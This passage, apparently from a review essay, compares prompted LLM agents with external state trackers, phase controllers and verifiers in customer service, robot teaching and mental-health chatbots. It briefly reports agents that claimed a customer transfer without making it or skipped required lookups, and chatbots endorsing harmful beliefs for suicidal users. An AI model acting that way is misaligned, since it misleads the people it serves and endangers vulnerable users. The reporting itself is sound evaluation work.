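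Even with PolicyGuide, 52 runs reached the right outcome without following the procedure, and Kang and colleagues didn't determine why. They did examine the 18 runs with the wrong outcome. In ten, the agent transferred the customer too early, when the policy still included a repair it could have tried. In the other eight, the agent said a transfer was needed but didn't make it. A telephone customer would then have to call again, but in a medical system the same failure could leave a patient waiting for a nurse who isn't coming.

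In a separate audit of successful retail runs that required an account change, the unguided agent skipped a required lookup before 47.6% of its changes, compared with 34.7% for PolicyGuide. These percentages depend heavily on how skipped lookups are counted. For the unguided airline agent, the same team reported 25.4% in this audit and 33.8% in the PolicyGuard paper.

### PolicyGuard and FlowAgent

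In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested whether a separate verifier does better than an agent that checks its own work. Whenever the agent is about to change an account, the verifier reads the conversation, the policy and a generated checklist, then either allows the change or blocks it and lists what is missing for the agent. In the control condition, the agent reviewed its own pending changes with the same policy and checklist.

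On the airline tasks, GPT 5.4 scored 0.460 without any check, 0.500 with self-review and 0.580 with the separate verifier. Both checks add a model call before each change, so extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the verifier's advantage. But the difference between the verifier and self-review is only four tasks out of 50.

The verifier needs access to the conversation. When Kang and colleagues withheld it from a version without the checklist, the agent failed all 104 runs that required a permitted change. When they included it, the agent succeeded in 26%. The tool call can be identical whether or not the customer has confirmed the booking, so a verifier that checks only the call must get one of the two cases wrong.

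A strict check can lower a good agent's score. ToolGuard, an earlier system that checks account changes with generated code, improved GPT 5.4's score but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.720 to 0.580 because it blocked too many legitimate changes. Generated rules can also contain mistakes. When GPT 5.4 wrote PolicyGuard's checklist, it omitted one of the airline's 43 requirements and copied a free baggage allowance as three bags instead of four. PolicyGuard's verifier can consult the original policy and may catch such an error, but code containing the wrong allowance would enforce it every time.

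In *FlowAgent*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried to enforce a procedure without making the conversation rigid. In their hospital booking example, every tool has a list of prerequisites, so the agent must check the hospital and then the department before it can search for appointments. Before the agent acts, controllers indicate which steps are not yet available. Other controllers reject a proposed action if a prerequisite is missing.

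Within these limits, the model decides what to do. If the patient switches from one hospital to another halfway through, the agent can run the hospital check again, whereas a flow chart would need an extra arrow. If she demands the result of a booking that hasn't happened, the controllers stop the agent from making up a result.

On the 40 telecom tasks, FlowAgent scored 0.350, about the same as PolicyGuard's 0.325 and far below PolicyGuide's 0.675. Kang and colleagues automatically converted their own graph into FlowAgent's format and used its published controllers, which check the prerequisites of tool calls and block repeated calls. Much of the telecom procedure consists of instructions to the customer, which those controllers don't cover. FlowAgent might score much higher if developers adapted it to these tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence against its general approach.

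### How weak was the unguided agent?

PolicyGuide raised the GPT 5.4 agent's telecom score from 38.4% of tasks solved to 86.6%, but the unguided score, which comes from a single run, is surprisingly low. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the same model scores 64.3% with reasoning turned off and 98.9% at the highest reasoning setting. The agent's score with PolicyGuide is therefore well below the model's best score without a guide.

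Kang and colleagues don't state which reasoning setting they used, and OpenAI's test conditions may have differed in other ways. For the older GPT-4.1, OpenAI reports 43.6% and Barres and colleagues report 34%, so the set-up alone can apparently change a score by about ten points, which is too little to explain the difference between 38.4% and 98.9%. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, says that frontier models routinely score above 80% in all three domains.

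PolicyGuide may therefore mostly supply reasoning that the agent could have done itself. Turning reasoning off to get faster replies makes little sense with a guide that lengthens a 46-second conversation to four minutes. A fairer baseline would let the unguided agent spend the same time reasoning. This objection applies less to the ablation because all its versions use the same agent, although a stronger agent might have made better use of the graph in its prompt.

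### Who picks the next step

The closest to an independent replication is a study from BMO, a Canadian bank. *STAGE* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned policies into graphs of small tasks, which people reviewed before the tests. A program runs one task at a time. It gives the model only the part of the policy needed for that task, stores the findings and follows the graph to the next task. In the baseline, a single agent receives the whole policy and manages the procedure itself.

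Luo and colleagues tested inexpensive models on τ²-bench retail and telecom, a set of investigations into referral abuse, and two of the bank's own procedures. STAGE raised Pass^3 in all 18 comparisons, by 7.5 to 66 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 32.5% to 92.5% in telecom.

The retail gains ranged from 10 to 45 points, so PolicyGuide's negligible retail gain doesn't mean that structure is useless for retail tasks in general. However, the larger gains were measured against a weaker baseline. In single runs, GPT-5.6 Luna alone solved 55.8% of the retail tasks, while GPT 5.4 solved 80.0% without PolicyGuide.

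An ablation by Luo and colleagues on telecom and card payment disputes comes closest to isolating phase control. They kept the graph, tasks, tools and attempt limit the same, but either let the model pick the next task or gave it the full policy at every step. The table shows Pass^3.

| | Telecom, GPT-5.6 Luna | Telecom, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Card disputes, GPT-5.6 Luna | Card disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
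|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, full policy | 32.5% | 25.0% | 54.0% | 24.0% |
| Graph, model picks the next task | 45.0% | 20.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% |
| Graph, program picks, full policy at each task | 70.0% | 25.0% | 64.0% | 16.0% |
| Graph, program picks, relevant policy only | 92.5% | 72.5% | 96.0% | 90.0% |

Letting the model pick the next task lowered the score in every column, by 12 to 56 points. I think this is the most direct evidence so far that program-controlled transitions can help. But the models could pick any task in the graph, including tasks that the policy didn't allow at that point. The scores might have fallen much less if the models had been limited to the permitted next tasks.

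The shorter instructions were just as important. When Claude Haiku 4.5 received the full policy at every task, it did no better than the single agent in telecom and worse on card disputes, even though the program still controlled every transition. A system that moves through phases correctly but repeats all its rules in each phase may therefore gain nothing.

The card disputes also show that an agent can often reach the right outcome without completing the procedure. In the cases with the longest procedures, the single agent reached the right outcome without attempting anything forbidden in 72% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, but it never completed all the required steps. STAGE reached the right outcome with every step complete in 70% to 91% of runs.

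The cost added by STAGE varied greatly between models. A telecom case cost about two cents instead of one with GPT-5.6 Luna, but Claude Haiku 4.5 cost 5 to 14 times as much. Luo and colleagues did not measure the work needed to write and maintain the graphs. Outsiders can't repeat the tests that produced the largest gains, which used the bank's own procedures.

### One prompt or a state graph for a robot

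*Adding Determinism to a Dialogue Agent for a Robotic Environment* (Garcia, Cocola and Aceta, 2026) compares a long prompt with a state graph for an agent that helps people teach a robot. An operator moves objects by hand from one area to another while the system records the demonstration for a robot arm to imitate. The agent answers questions and tells the robot when each demonstration starts and ends. These commands must follow a fixed order, but a wrong command would usually spoil a recording rather than injure anyone.

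The prompt-only version was a strong baseline. Its prompt described the agent's role, the permitted actions and their prerequisites, and what to do when a prerequisite was missing, and it included examples. In the version with a state graph, one model call identified what the operator wanted to do, code checked whether the current state allowed it, and another model call wrote the reply. The state-graph version therefore used an extra model call, which may account for part of its advantage.

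Garcia and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 20 billion parameters in five scenarios, totaling 166 iterations per model. They ran the Qwen models both with and without reasoning. A human reviewer judged whether the agent had selected the right action. Each cell gives two shares of correct actions, the first for the prompt and the second for the state graph.

| Model | Normal order | Unsure operator | Invalid or misordered actions | Repeated runs | Vague or manipulative input |
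|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.632 → 1.000 | 0.812 → 0.625 | 0.857 → 0.643 | 0.172 → 0.207 | 0.533 → 0.756 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.579 → 0.947 | 0.812 → 0.938 | 0.571 → 0.893 | 0.655 → 0.966 | 0.511 → 0.889 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.737 → 0.842 | 0.750 → 0.875 | 0.750 → 0.821 | 0.897 → 0.897 | 0.533 → 0.756 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 0.947 → 0.947 | 0.750 → 0.875 | 0.929 → 0.857 | 0.879 → 0.966 | 0.800 → 0.889 |
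| Qwen3 8B | 0.947 → 0.947 | 0.562 → 0.875 | 0.643 → 0.786 | 0.931 → 0.966 | 0.778 → 0.867 |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning | 0.842 → 0.947 | 0.938 → 0.812 | 0.857 → 0.893 | 0.897 → 0.966 | 0.933 → 0.889 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.842 → 0.947 | 0.875 → 0.812 | 0.750 → 0.821 | 0.759 → 0.966 | 0.578 → 0.867 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.789 → 0.947 | 0.875 → 0.938 | 0.929 → 0.929 | 0.931 → 0.828 | 0.756 → 0.867 |

The state graph did better in 29 of the 40 comparisons, the same in four and worse in seven. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most. In the repeated runs, where the operator completed several series of demonstrations before giving an invalid command, the model's accuracy rose from 0.655 to 0.966, or from 38 to 56 correct actions out of 58. Across all five scenarios, Llama chose about 154 of 166 actions correctly with the state graph. The best result with a prompt alone was about 149, from the larger Qwen3 14B with reasoning.

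The accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, fell from 0.931 to 0.828 in the repeated runs, a loss of six correct actions. Some of the seven reversals may be chance, because the scenario with an unsure operator had only 16 iterations. Garcia and colleagues suggest that reasoning can lead a model away from the constraints of the task, but Qwen3 14B also did slightly worse with an unsure operator when reasoning was off.

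The design may contribute to the reversals. The first model call interprets the operator's words before the code checks the current state. If the model misinterprets a valid request, the code may reject it or accept a different action that happens to be allowed. With a single prompt, the model can use the whole conversation when it chooses an action.

The state graph's advantage in long sessions could also come partly from the prompted agent's limited memory. That agent discarded its oldest messages when the conversation exceeded a token limit, so it could miscount the demonstrations. Storing the count prevents this, but a model that can hold the whole conversation might also avoid it.

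The state graph added two to seven seconds to each reply in most configurations. It added 39 seconds for Qwen3 14B with reasoning and 45 seconds for GPT-OSS 20B, both too long for an operator waiting to start the next demonstration.

In the repeated runs, Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, chose the right action only 17% of the time with the prompt and 21% with the state graph. Yet the reviewer judged about 90% of its messages relevant in both versions. An operator listening to those messages would have had little reason to suspect that the robot was receiving the wrong commands.

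## Results in counselling and crisis conversations

A program has to infer whether someone intends to end their life from what that person writes, whereas it can simply look up whether a customer has paid a bill. People often reveal suicidal intent slowly or indirectly. A counsellor who asks a list of risk questions too early may also lose the trust a person needs to answer honestly. AMIE's clinic study excluded mental health complaints, so it provides no evidence on these problems.

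### Risk that builds over a conversation

Clinicians sometimes disagree about when a conversation becomes dangerous. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), Areias, Botelho and colleagues asked licensed psychologists to mark where simulated conversations first showed a real risk of self-harm or harm to others. Among the conversations where at least two of them saw a risk, they chose the same turn in 61% and were more than one turn apart in 25%. There is therefore no exact turn at which a program should change phase if it is meant to do so at the first sign of risk.

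In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), concerning chatbot replies became more common as simulated conversations went on, and the increase was steeper with users showing mania or psychosis than with depressed users. Some conversations deteriorated gradually, others went wrong just after the first turn, and some got worse and then recovered. A safeguard that checks one message at a time could easily miss gradual deterioration.

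Recognising the risk does not ensure a safe response either. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Liao, Lim and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations between public chatbots and simulated users who were either considering or planning suicide. GPT-5.4, used as an automatic rater, judged whether the chatbot recognised the risk. It also counted harmful behaviours, such as endorsing harmful beliefs or taking the place of professional care. The table covers the four general-purpose chatbots.

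| Chatbot | Conversations with risk recognised | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 35.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 82.5% |

Claude and Grok recognised the risk about equally often, but Grok reached the harm threshold eight times as often. The choice of chatbot can therefore make a large difference before anyone adds a controller. A record containing only "suicide risk: present" would have added little to what Grok had already detected. These are commercial products with their own instructions and safeguards, so the results don't show how the bare models would perform with a good prompt.

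### The argument for keeping therapy phases outside the model

Many treatments depend on the order of their steps. *Balancing Personalization and Protocol Fidelity*, a 2026 workshop position paper by Devilee, Yu and colleagues, uses the example of Competitive Memory Training, a seven-phase treatment for low self-esteem. The patient first describes a negative self-image, then collects memories that contradict it and strengthens them with imagery, music and posture. The patient doesn't apply the new self-image to situations that trigger insecurity until the fifth phase. A chatbot that brings up such a situation in the second phase could undermine the treatment even if it sounds kind.

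Devilee and colleagues argue that a prompt can influence but not enforce this order, because the model may give the instructions less weight as the conversation gets longer. They propose moving the protocol into a program with four levels of control. The first level fixes the system's role and its general stop rules. The second lists what the model is allowed to do in the current phase. In the first phase, for instance, it can reflect and summarise but not challenge the patient's beliefs. The third level tracks progress and determines when to start the next phase, and the fourth logs these decisions so that clinicians can compare the treatment with the protocol.

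Devilee and colleagues argue for external control without a comparative trial. Part of their argument is weaker than it looks, because a model would probably have to judge whether a positive memory has become strong enough for the next phase, as with the transitions in AMIE. They accept that their design adds complexity, that rigid guardrails can exclude good replies, and that following a protocol doesn't prove that patients benefit. They still call external control necessary for clinical reliability, which only a comparison with a well-prompted model could establish.

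### Missed risk and needless escalation

Areias and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. In their system, a small classifier reads each message together with the earlier conversation. If it flags possible danger, a reasoning model checks whether the risk is current and real rather than a figure of speech or a past event. If the model confirms the risk, the program gives the chatbot a crisis protocol to follow in its reply.

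Areias and colleagues continued each simulated conversation twice from the point where a risk was first confirmed, once with this safety layer and once without it. The psychologists rated the replies without being told there were two versions. The table shows the estimated chance of each kind of reply, first without the layer and then with it.

| Response to risk | GPT-5-chat | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
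| Appropriate escalation | 62.9% → 88.5% | 28.3% → 87.5% |
| Too weak | 31.5% → 6.2% | 63.9% → 4.3% |
| No response to the risk | 1.6% → 0.1% | 1.3% → 0.1% |
| Too strong | 3.9% → 5.2% | 6.5% → 8.1% |

Weak responses became much rarer, with no clear increase in excessive ones. The two models started far apart and finished almost level, so the protocol probably affected the final results more than the choice of model did. The size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 7 to 50 percentage points for GPT-5-chat.

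The layer never detected the risk in 21 of the 264 conversations where at least one psychologist saw it. Those users would have received the same replies as without the layer. In another 92 conversations, it reacted at least one turn later than the psychologists. A one-turn delay could matter if a user is describing a plan to harm themselves that night, though it may not in less urgent conversations.

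It also raised a false alarm in about 15% of the 136 safe conversations, always for harm to others and never for self-harm. But with a sample this small, the true false-alarm rate for self-harm could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence. If one user in a hundred were at risk of suicide, that rate would produce roughly two false alarms for every correct one. The psychologists rated escalation only in conversations with real risk, so the study doesn't show how a needless crisis reply affects a safe conversation.

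The experiment's main weakness is that the unguided models had no crisis protocol in their instructions, so it can't separate the benefit of the controller from that of the protocol text. Areias and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than a third of replies were inappropriate even when system prompts encouraged good ones, but that study didn't test their protocol. No clinician-rated test appears to have compared the same crisis protocol in a prompt and in an external controller. All the patients were also simulated, and most of the team works for Sword Health, a digital health company.

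Simpler controllers can make crude mistakes. The system in *Deterministic Retrieval-Grounded Language Models for Clinical Counseling* (2026) checks messages for crisis keywords and for similarity to known crisis messages. When it finds a match, it bypasses the model and sends a prewritten message with emergency contacts. Removing this step lowered an auto-rater's safety score from 4.61 to 3.72 out of 5, but the step raised false alarms in 10 of 783 English cases. One person had written "I don't want to die, and I'm not suicidal", and another wanted relationship advice and mentioned someone else's suicide attempt. The failure analysis has no category for missed crises, so it's impossible to tell whether the step catches enough real crises to justify the false alarms.

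### Keeping to a counselling protocol

In *From Stateless to Situated* (2026), Zhao, Clover and Li tested stored state and phase control together. Their system, LEKIA, moves through assessment, education, intervention and homework stages based on cognitive behavioural therapy. It can advance only if the current stage's work is complete and the user seems willing. If the user refuses, it waits three turns before offering again.

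The evaluation compared LEKIA with two prompted versions of the same model, DeepSeek-V3. One had a single prompt without stages. The other had a prompt for each stage, including the gates and the waiting period, but no stored record of progress. The first three rows below come from 300 conversations with simulated users, and the last two from 50 with highly resistant ones.

| Share of conversations | Single prompt | Stage prompts | LEKIA |
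|---|---|---|---|
| Education completed | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Intervention completed | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Homework plan agreed | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Respected a refusal at once | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Repeated the offer too soon | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

Code succeeds most clearly at enforcing the waiting period, because counting three turns requires no judgement. Recognising a refusal does require judgement, and LEKIA failed to respect a refusal immediately in 8 of the 50 conversations. This contradicts Zhao and colleagues' claim that the design makes it impossible to advance against a person's will.

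Zhao and colleagues also conclude that partial control is worse than none. The results for the intervention stage and repeated offers fit this conclusion, but stage prompts did better than the single prompt on education, homework and immediate respect for refusals. The single prompt's homework score is also unreliable. They report 0.21 overall, but between 0.32 and 0.61 for each of the seven most common kinds of distress. The remaining kinds are too rare to bring the average down that far, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The grading criteria also come from the stages, which favours LEKIA over a single prompt that never mentions them.

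LEKIA updates its record in the background, because waiting for the update would take about 18 seconds. Each reply therefore uses the recent messages and a summary from the previous turn, on the assumption that psychological states usually change gradually. That assumption fails when someone suddenly discloses a suicide plan, so a system like this needs a separate interrupt that works in every phase.

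A program can also check the wording of each reply before the user sees it. Pelekhov's *RAVR-S*, a paper listed for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes a verifier that checks a draft against 58 typed conditions and lists the violations. A separate model call estimates the patient's trust, distress and fatigue, each on a scale from 0 to 3. The system uses the predicted changes in this state to score three candidate replies, picks the best and can then repair specific violations.

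An earlier version, RAVR, had the verifier and repair step but didn't track the patient's state. Ten raters compared it with three baselines:

| Method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Self-Refine (the model criticises and rewrites its reply) | 73.5% |
| RAVR | 60.7% |
| Regenerate×3 (three attempts) | 34.3% |
| Unmodified model | 31.3% |

Checking explicit rules therefore did worse than ordinary self-criticism. In a second round, 20 raters with advanced psychology degrees compared RAVR-S with the two strongest baselines and preferred it in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties. This is weaker evidence for tracking the patient's state than it appears, because the raters and the material had also changed. The second round used three-turn dialogues chosen to be sensitive to the patient's state, where RAVR-S should do best.

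In an automated test with eight-turn sessions, RAVR-S always complied with the policy and put harmful pressure on the patient in 4.2% of cases, compared with 37.5% for Self-Refine. Self-criticism may improve a single reply while making the model less responsive to a patient who is getting tired or upset. But the automated measures resemble what RAVR-S is built to optimise, so the human comparison is stronger evidence.

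Zeng and Nakano (2025), in *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems*, separate the effect of recording the dialogue state from the effect of deciding how to use it. In motivational interviewing, the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change and avoids unrequested advice. Their system stores goals, problems, experiences and plans as separate frames, so one client can have a goal of losing weight and two distinct obstacles. GPT-4o rewrites the whole state after each message, and sometimes drops old frames or adds duplicates. A program then compares the new state with the previous one and merges in the differences. This merge is meant to prevent the loss of correct entries, but Zeng and Nakano didn't test it separately.

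A second step chooses the kind of reply, such as a question or a summary, and the frames it should address, using similar moments from professional sessions as examples. In a study with 192 crowd workers, trained annotators found that 9.8% of sentences from a model prompted with sample dialogues broke the principles of motivational interviewing, by confronting clients or persuading them without permission. The figure was 0.0% for the full system and 13.7% for a version with the record but not the second step, so the record alone did no better than prompting with sample dialogues.

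### Whether control makes replies colder

Scripted control made a chatbot sound more natural, not more like a form, in the best test with real users. In *Structure Matters* (2026), Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues randomly assigned 66 Farsi speakers to one of three GPT-4o chatbots for eight days. One followed a 12-state therapy program, another had the same prompts joined into one, and the third had no therapy instructions. Scripted control could still move someone on just as they were about to say something important.

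Users rated the structured version 3.96 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.04 for the single prompt and 3.21 for the unguided model. Empathy scores were 3.73, 3.44 and 3.90 respectively. Neither empathy nor trust differed significantly. The structured version's messages averaged 230 characters, compared with 409 for the single prompt and 635 for the unguided model. Shorter messages may explain much of the gain in naturalness, and a designer could ask for them in a prompt. The structured version also had a long-term memory that the others lacked.

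The program's phases left room for disclosure. It required at least two messages about the user's feelings before moving on, and users who wanted to say more could enter an open conversation of at least four messages. Contrary to what critics of scripts expect, such minimums can stop a chatbot from rushing towards an exercise.

Clinicians' ratings don't show a general loss of warmth either. In Areias and colleagues' test, the safety layer improved rapport for Qwen and had no clear effect for GPT-5-chat, though the psychologists agreed only weakly on this measure. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial by the company Limbic, in which 227 people had live sessions with a standalone model, the same model with Limbic's clinical reasoning layer, or a human therapist.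 Blinded clinicians scored the layered models 43% higher than the standalone ones on a scale of therapeutic competence and rated them higher for empathy. The layer is proprietary, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement comes from state or phase control.

Users may still prefer a system that breaks the protocol. Zeng and Nakano's participants felt most motivated by the prompted model, which gave them practical advice. The structured system kept asking questions even when people explicitly requested suggestions. Zeng and Nakano see this preference as a sign of overreliance on AI. They also have some evidence that the questions worked. In conversations about diet, clients made 3.96 statements in favour of change per session with the structured system and 1.96 with the prompted one. When clients could choose any topic, both systems averaged 3.88.

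Prompted models can discourage disclosure too. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that an open model nearly always expressed empathy and recommended a source of help, but was unlikely to invite a person at risk to keep talking. Hard-coded rules can produce even colder replies. The keyword-based counselling system replied that it had "insufficient local data" 43 times, including once to a person whose marriage had suddenly ended.

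There is even less evidence on clinical outcomes. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 16% of chatbot interventions based on language models have been rigorously tested for clinical efficacy. Limbic reports a recovery rate of 52% among the app users with the most exposure to its layer and 33% among those with less, but people who were already improving may have used the app more. None of these experiments randomly assigned people at real risk of suicide to a well-prompted model or a phase-controlled one, so it is not known how either design affects what such people disclose or whether they get help.

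## Whether stronger models and better prompts remove the advantage

Several of the gains described in earlier sections shrank with stronger models. AMIE's reasoning chain did not improve diagnosis on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Saley and colleagues' Bayesian network barely helped the largest models. If this continues, a developer who builds a state tracker and a phase controller today may soon be maintaining components that don't help, or that even make a good model worse.

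### The case for prompting alone

Models follow long procedures better with each release. OpenAI reports that, with reasoning turned off, GPT-4.1 scores 43.6% on the telecom part of τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 scores 57.2% and GPT-5.4 scores 64.3%. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 scores 98.9%, so a scaffold could raise its single-attempt success rate by at most 1.1 percentage points.

A prompt is also easier to write and change than a controller. *Conversation Routines*, a framework from January 2025, puts whole workflows into the prompt in plain language. A clinic that wants to ask about jaw pain can add a sentence to the prompt, whereas with a controller someone has to add a slot, change the guard condition and test both.

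OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.5* advises starting with the smallest prompt that still meets the product's requirements. According to the guide, older prompts often spell out every step because earlier models needed more help staying on track, but with GPT-5.5 the extra steps can add noise and make answers mechanical. It recommends describing the outcome and letting the model choose how to reach it.

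The guide makes an exception for tasks where the exact path matters, and it reserves words such as "always" and "never" for rules that must hold in every case, including safety rules. A chest-pain protocol contains many such tasks and rules. The guide also recommends OpenAI's software tools for managing state and handing work between agents. It therefore supports shorter prompts, but only partly supports removing the program around the model.

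### A comparison that the prompt won

*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental support for prompting alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed flow charts while talking to simulated customers about travel bookings (14 nodes), Zoom problems (14 nodes) and insurance claims (55 nodes). In one version, the system prompt contained the entire flow chart. In the other, LangGraph, a popular framework for building controllers, gave the model only the current node's instructions, and a separate model call chose the next node wherever the chart branched.

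The table shows the results for 200 conversations per task and version. Each cell gives the prompt's result first and the controller's second.

| | Travel | Zoom support | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed conversations | 11.5% / 24.0% | 0.5% / 9.0% | 5.0% / 17.0% |
| Model calls per conversation | 8.7 / 10.8 | 6.9 / 9.4 | 10.0 / 17.3 |
| Tokens per conversation | 27,687 / 17,645 | 21,429 / 12,517 | 68,132 / 42,876 |

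A conversation failed if an auto-rater gave it 3 or less out of 5 for completing the procedure. The auto-rater was also a Claude model, which might favour text that Claude wrote freely, so Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 regrade all 1,200 conversations. On GPT-4.1's grades, the prompt was significantly better in 11 of 15 comparisons and the controller in none, although the prompt's lead in naturalness almost disappeared.

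This is a fairer test of prompting than most, because both versions had the same model and the same procedure. But the controller was limited. It stored the conversation history and the current node but no separate record of the customer's facts, and it relied on a model to judge every branch. It also hid the rest of the procedure from the model. Hiding it isn't always harmful, since the bank's STAGE system did best when the model saw only the relevant part of the policy. STAGE's tasks involved account lookups, which produce definite results to carry from one step to the next, while Dennis and colleagues' tasks involved only conversation. They accept that a controller may still help when an agent uses outside tools or when the model is weaker.

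Their published examples are less convincing than their totals. They blame the controller for losing track of whether a budget of €2,600 was per person or for the whole group, but in the excerpt the simulated customer first calls it a total for four people and later says it is per person. In the Zoom example, both agents suggested checking the browser's microphone permission. The prompted agent's simulated customer found that it was off, while the controlled agent's customer said it was already on, so the controlled agent had a harder problem to solve. Such chance differences should largely even out over 200 conversations.

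None of the three tasks included an emergency, and the grading did not score forbidden actions separately. The experiment measures how well a conversation usually goes, which is only part of the information needed to evaluate a chest-pain service.

### When a correction layer starts to do harm

Part of the objection to scaffolds is arithmetic. Suppose a model is right with probability *p*, and an added layer repairs a share *r* of its wrong outputs and preserves a share *k* of its right ones. The layer gains (1 − p)r and loses p(1 − k), so it helps only if

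(1 − p) · r > p · (1 − k)

The two sides are equal when p = r / (r + 1 − k). For the State–Action Controller, which edits a model's database queries, Dokme and Heck measured r = 0.401 and k = 0.965, so the controller would start to do harm once the model was right more than about 92% of the time. The table applies the same formula to their other methods.

| Layer | Break-even accuracy | Net change per 100 outputs if the model is 50% right | If it is 95% right |
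|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted reconstruction, no examples | 30% | −14.4 | −46.2 |
| Trained tracker | 54% | +2.8 | −30.9 |
| State–Action Controller | 92% | +18.3 | −1.3 |
| Controller with cautious thresholds | 98% | +13.2 | +0.9 |

These figures are illustrative because they assume that *r* and *k* stay fixed as the model improves. Dokme and Heck measured *r* and *k* on models that got only 31.8% of queries exactly right, and the formula is approximate even for those models. It predicts 58.0% with the controller, compared with a measured 62.1%. It also predicts a small loss for prompted reconstruction, which produced a small gain. One likely reason for these errors is that correcting a query changes the rest of the conversation.

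The repair rate, *r*, could easily fall. The controller restored 83% of the requirements that a model had left out, but only 13% of those for which the model favoured a wrong value. If a stronger model stopped leaving requirements out, *r* would drop towards 0.13 and the break-even point to about 79%. But a layer that is itself a model call should improve as models do, so its preservation rate may rise.

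For a very accurate model, preserving correct outputs matters far more than repairing errors. If a model is right 98.9% of the time, a verifier that repairs 40% of its errors must preserve about 99.6% of its correct outputs to break even. If the verifier spoiled 1% of them, it would make the system less accurate.

The formula also counts every error equally, which a medical service shouldn't do. In the chest-pain example, a missed heart attack had a loss of 100 and a needless referral a loss of 5. Suppose a layer with the controller's rates repairs only missed heart attacks and introduces only needless referrals. Each repair then offsets 20 new errors, and the break-even point rises from 92% to 99.6%. If the layer instead turned correct referrals into advice to stay at home, the break-even point would fall well below 92%.

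### Gains across model families

Kang and colleagues ran PolicyGuide on the airline tasks with agents from three companies. All three used the same policy graph, and each agent and its verifier were the same model. The table shows Pass^4.

| Agent | No guide | Check on account changes only (PolicyGuard) | PolicyGuide | Gain over no guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
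| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.06 |

Claude had the best score without a guide and gained the least from PolicyGuide. It scored the same with PolicyGuide as with the simpler check, both at refusing forbidden changes and at completing permitted ones. PolicyGuide removed about 30% of GPT 5.4's failures and 38% of Gemini's but only 21% of Claude's, so Claude's smaller gain doesn't just come from having fewer failures to fix.

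Claude without any guide also did better than either of the other agents with PolicyGuide. On these figures, a company choosing between a better model and a verifier that runs before every reply would do well to try the better model first.

Three models are too few to establish a trend, and Claude's gain is three tasks out of 50. The airline policy also has few rules about the order of steps, so a workflow graph has little to enforce. Kang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on telecom, where a strong agent might still have benefited from the graph.

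### Scaffolds for the strongest agents

The clearest evidence that stronger models gain less from scaffolding comes from software repair. In the *SWE-bench Verified* test, agents fix real faults in published code. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. With Claude Opus 4.5, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code scored 76.8%, and a much more elaborate one scored 77.6%.

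*Beyond the Model* (2026) also found that complex scaffolds add less on this test as models improve. The relation isn't linear, since very weak models may be unable to use a complex scaffold at all. The pattern may not hold for less defined work. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes a comparison of ten models in which, as capability rose, the gains shrank on software repair but grew on open-ended work in a code repository.

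The prediction that stronger models gain less from scaffolding failed in a preregistered test. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models on questions that require searching the web, reading files and working through several steps. The baseline scaffold was a loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. One alternative had the model write a plan before executing it, and another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

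| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the three Claude models fit the prediction that the advantage shrinks as models get stronger well. On the harder ones, Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap, scoring 56% with the simple loop and 84% with the three roles. An assistant that looks reliable with a bare prompt on routine cases may therefore still need help with difficult ones.

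The 28-point gap is probably larger than what structure alone contributes. The simple loop had a different web tool, so part of the gap may come from the tools. The table also leaves out many Claude runs that were broken by a fault in Anthropic's interface. If those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus is 14 points. Starace also turned reasoning off for every model, so it is unclear whether Opus could have done the planning by itself with reasoning on.

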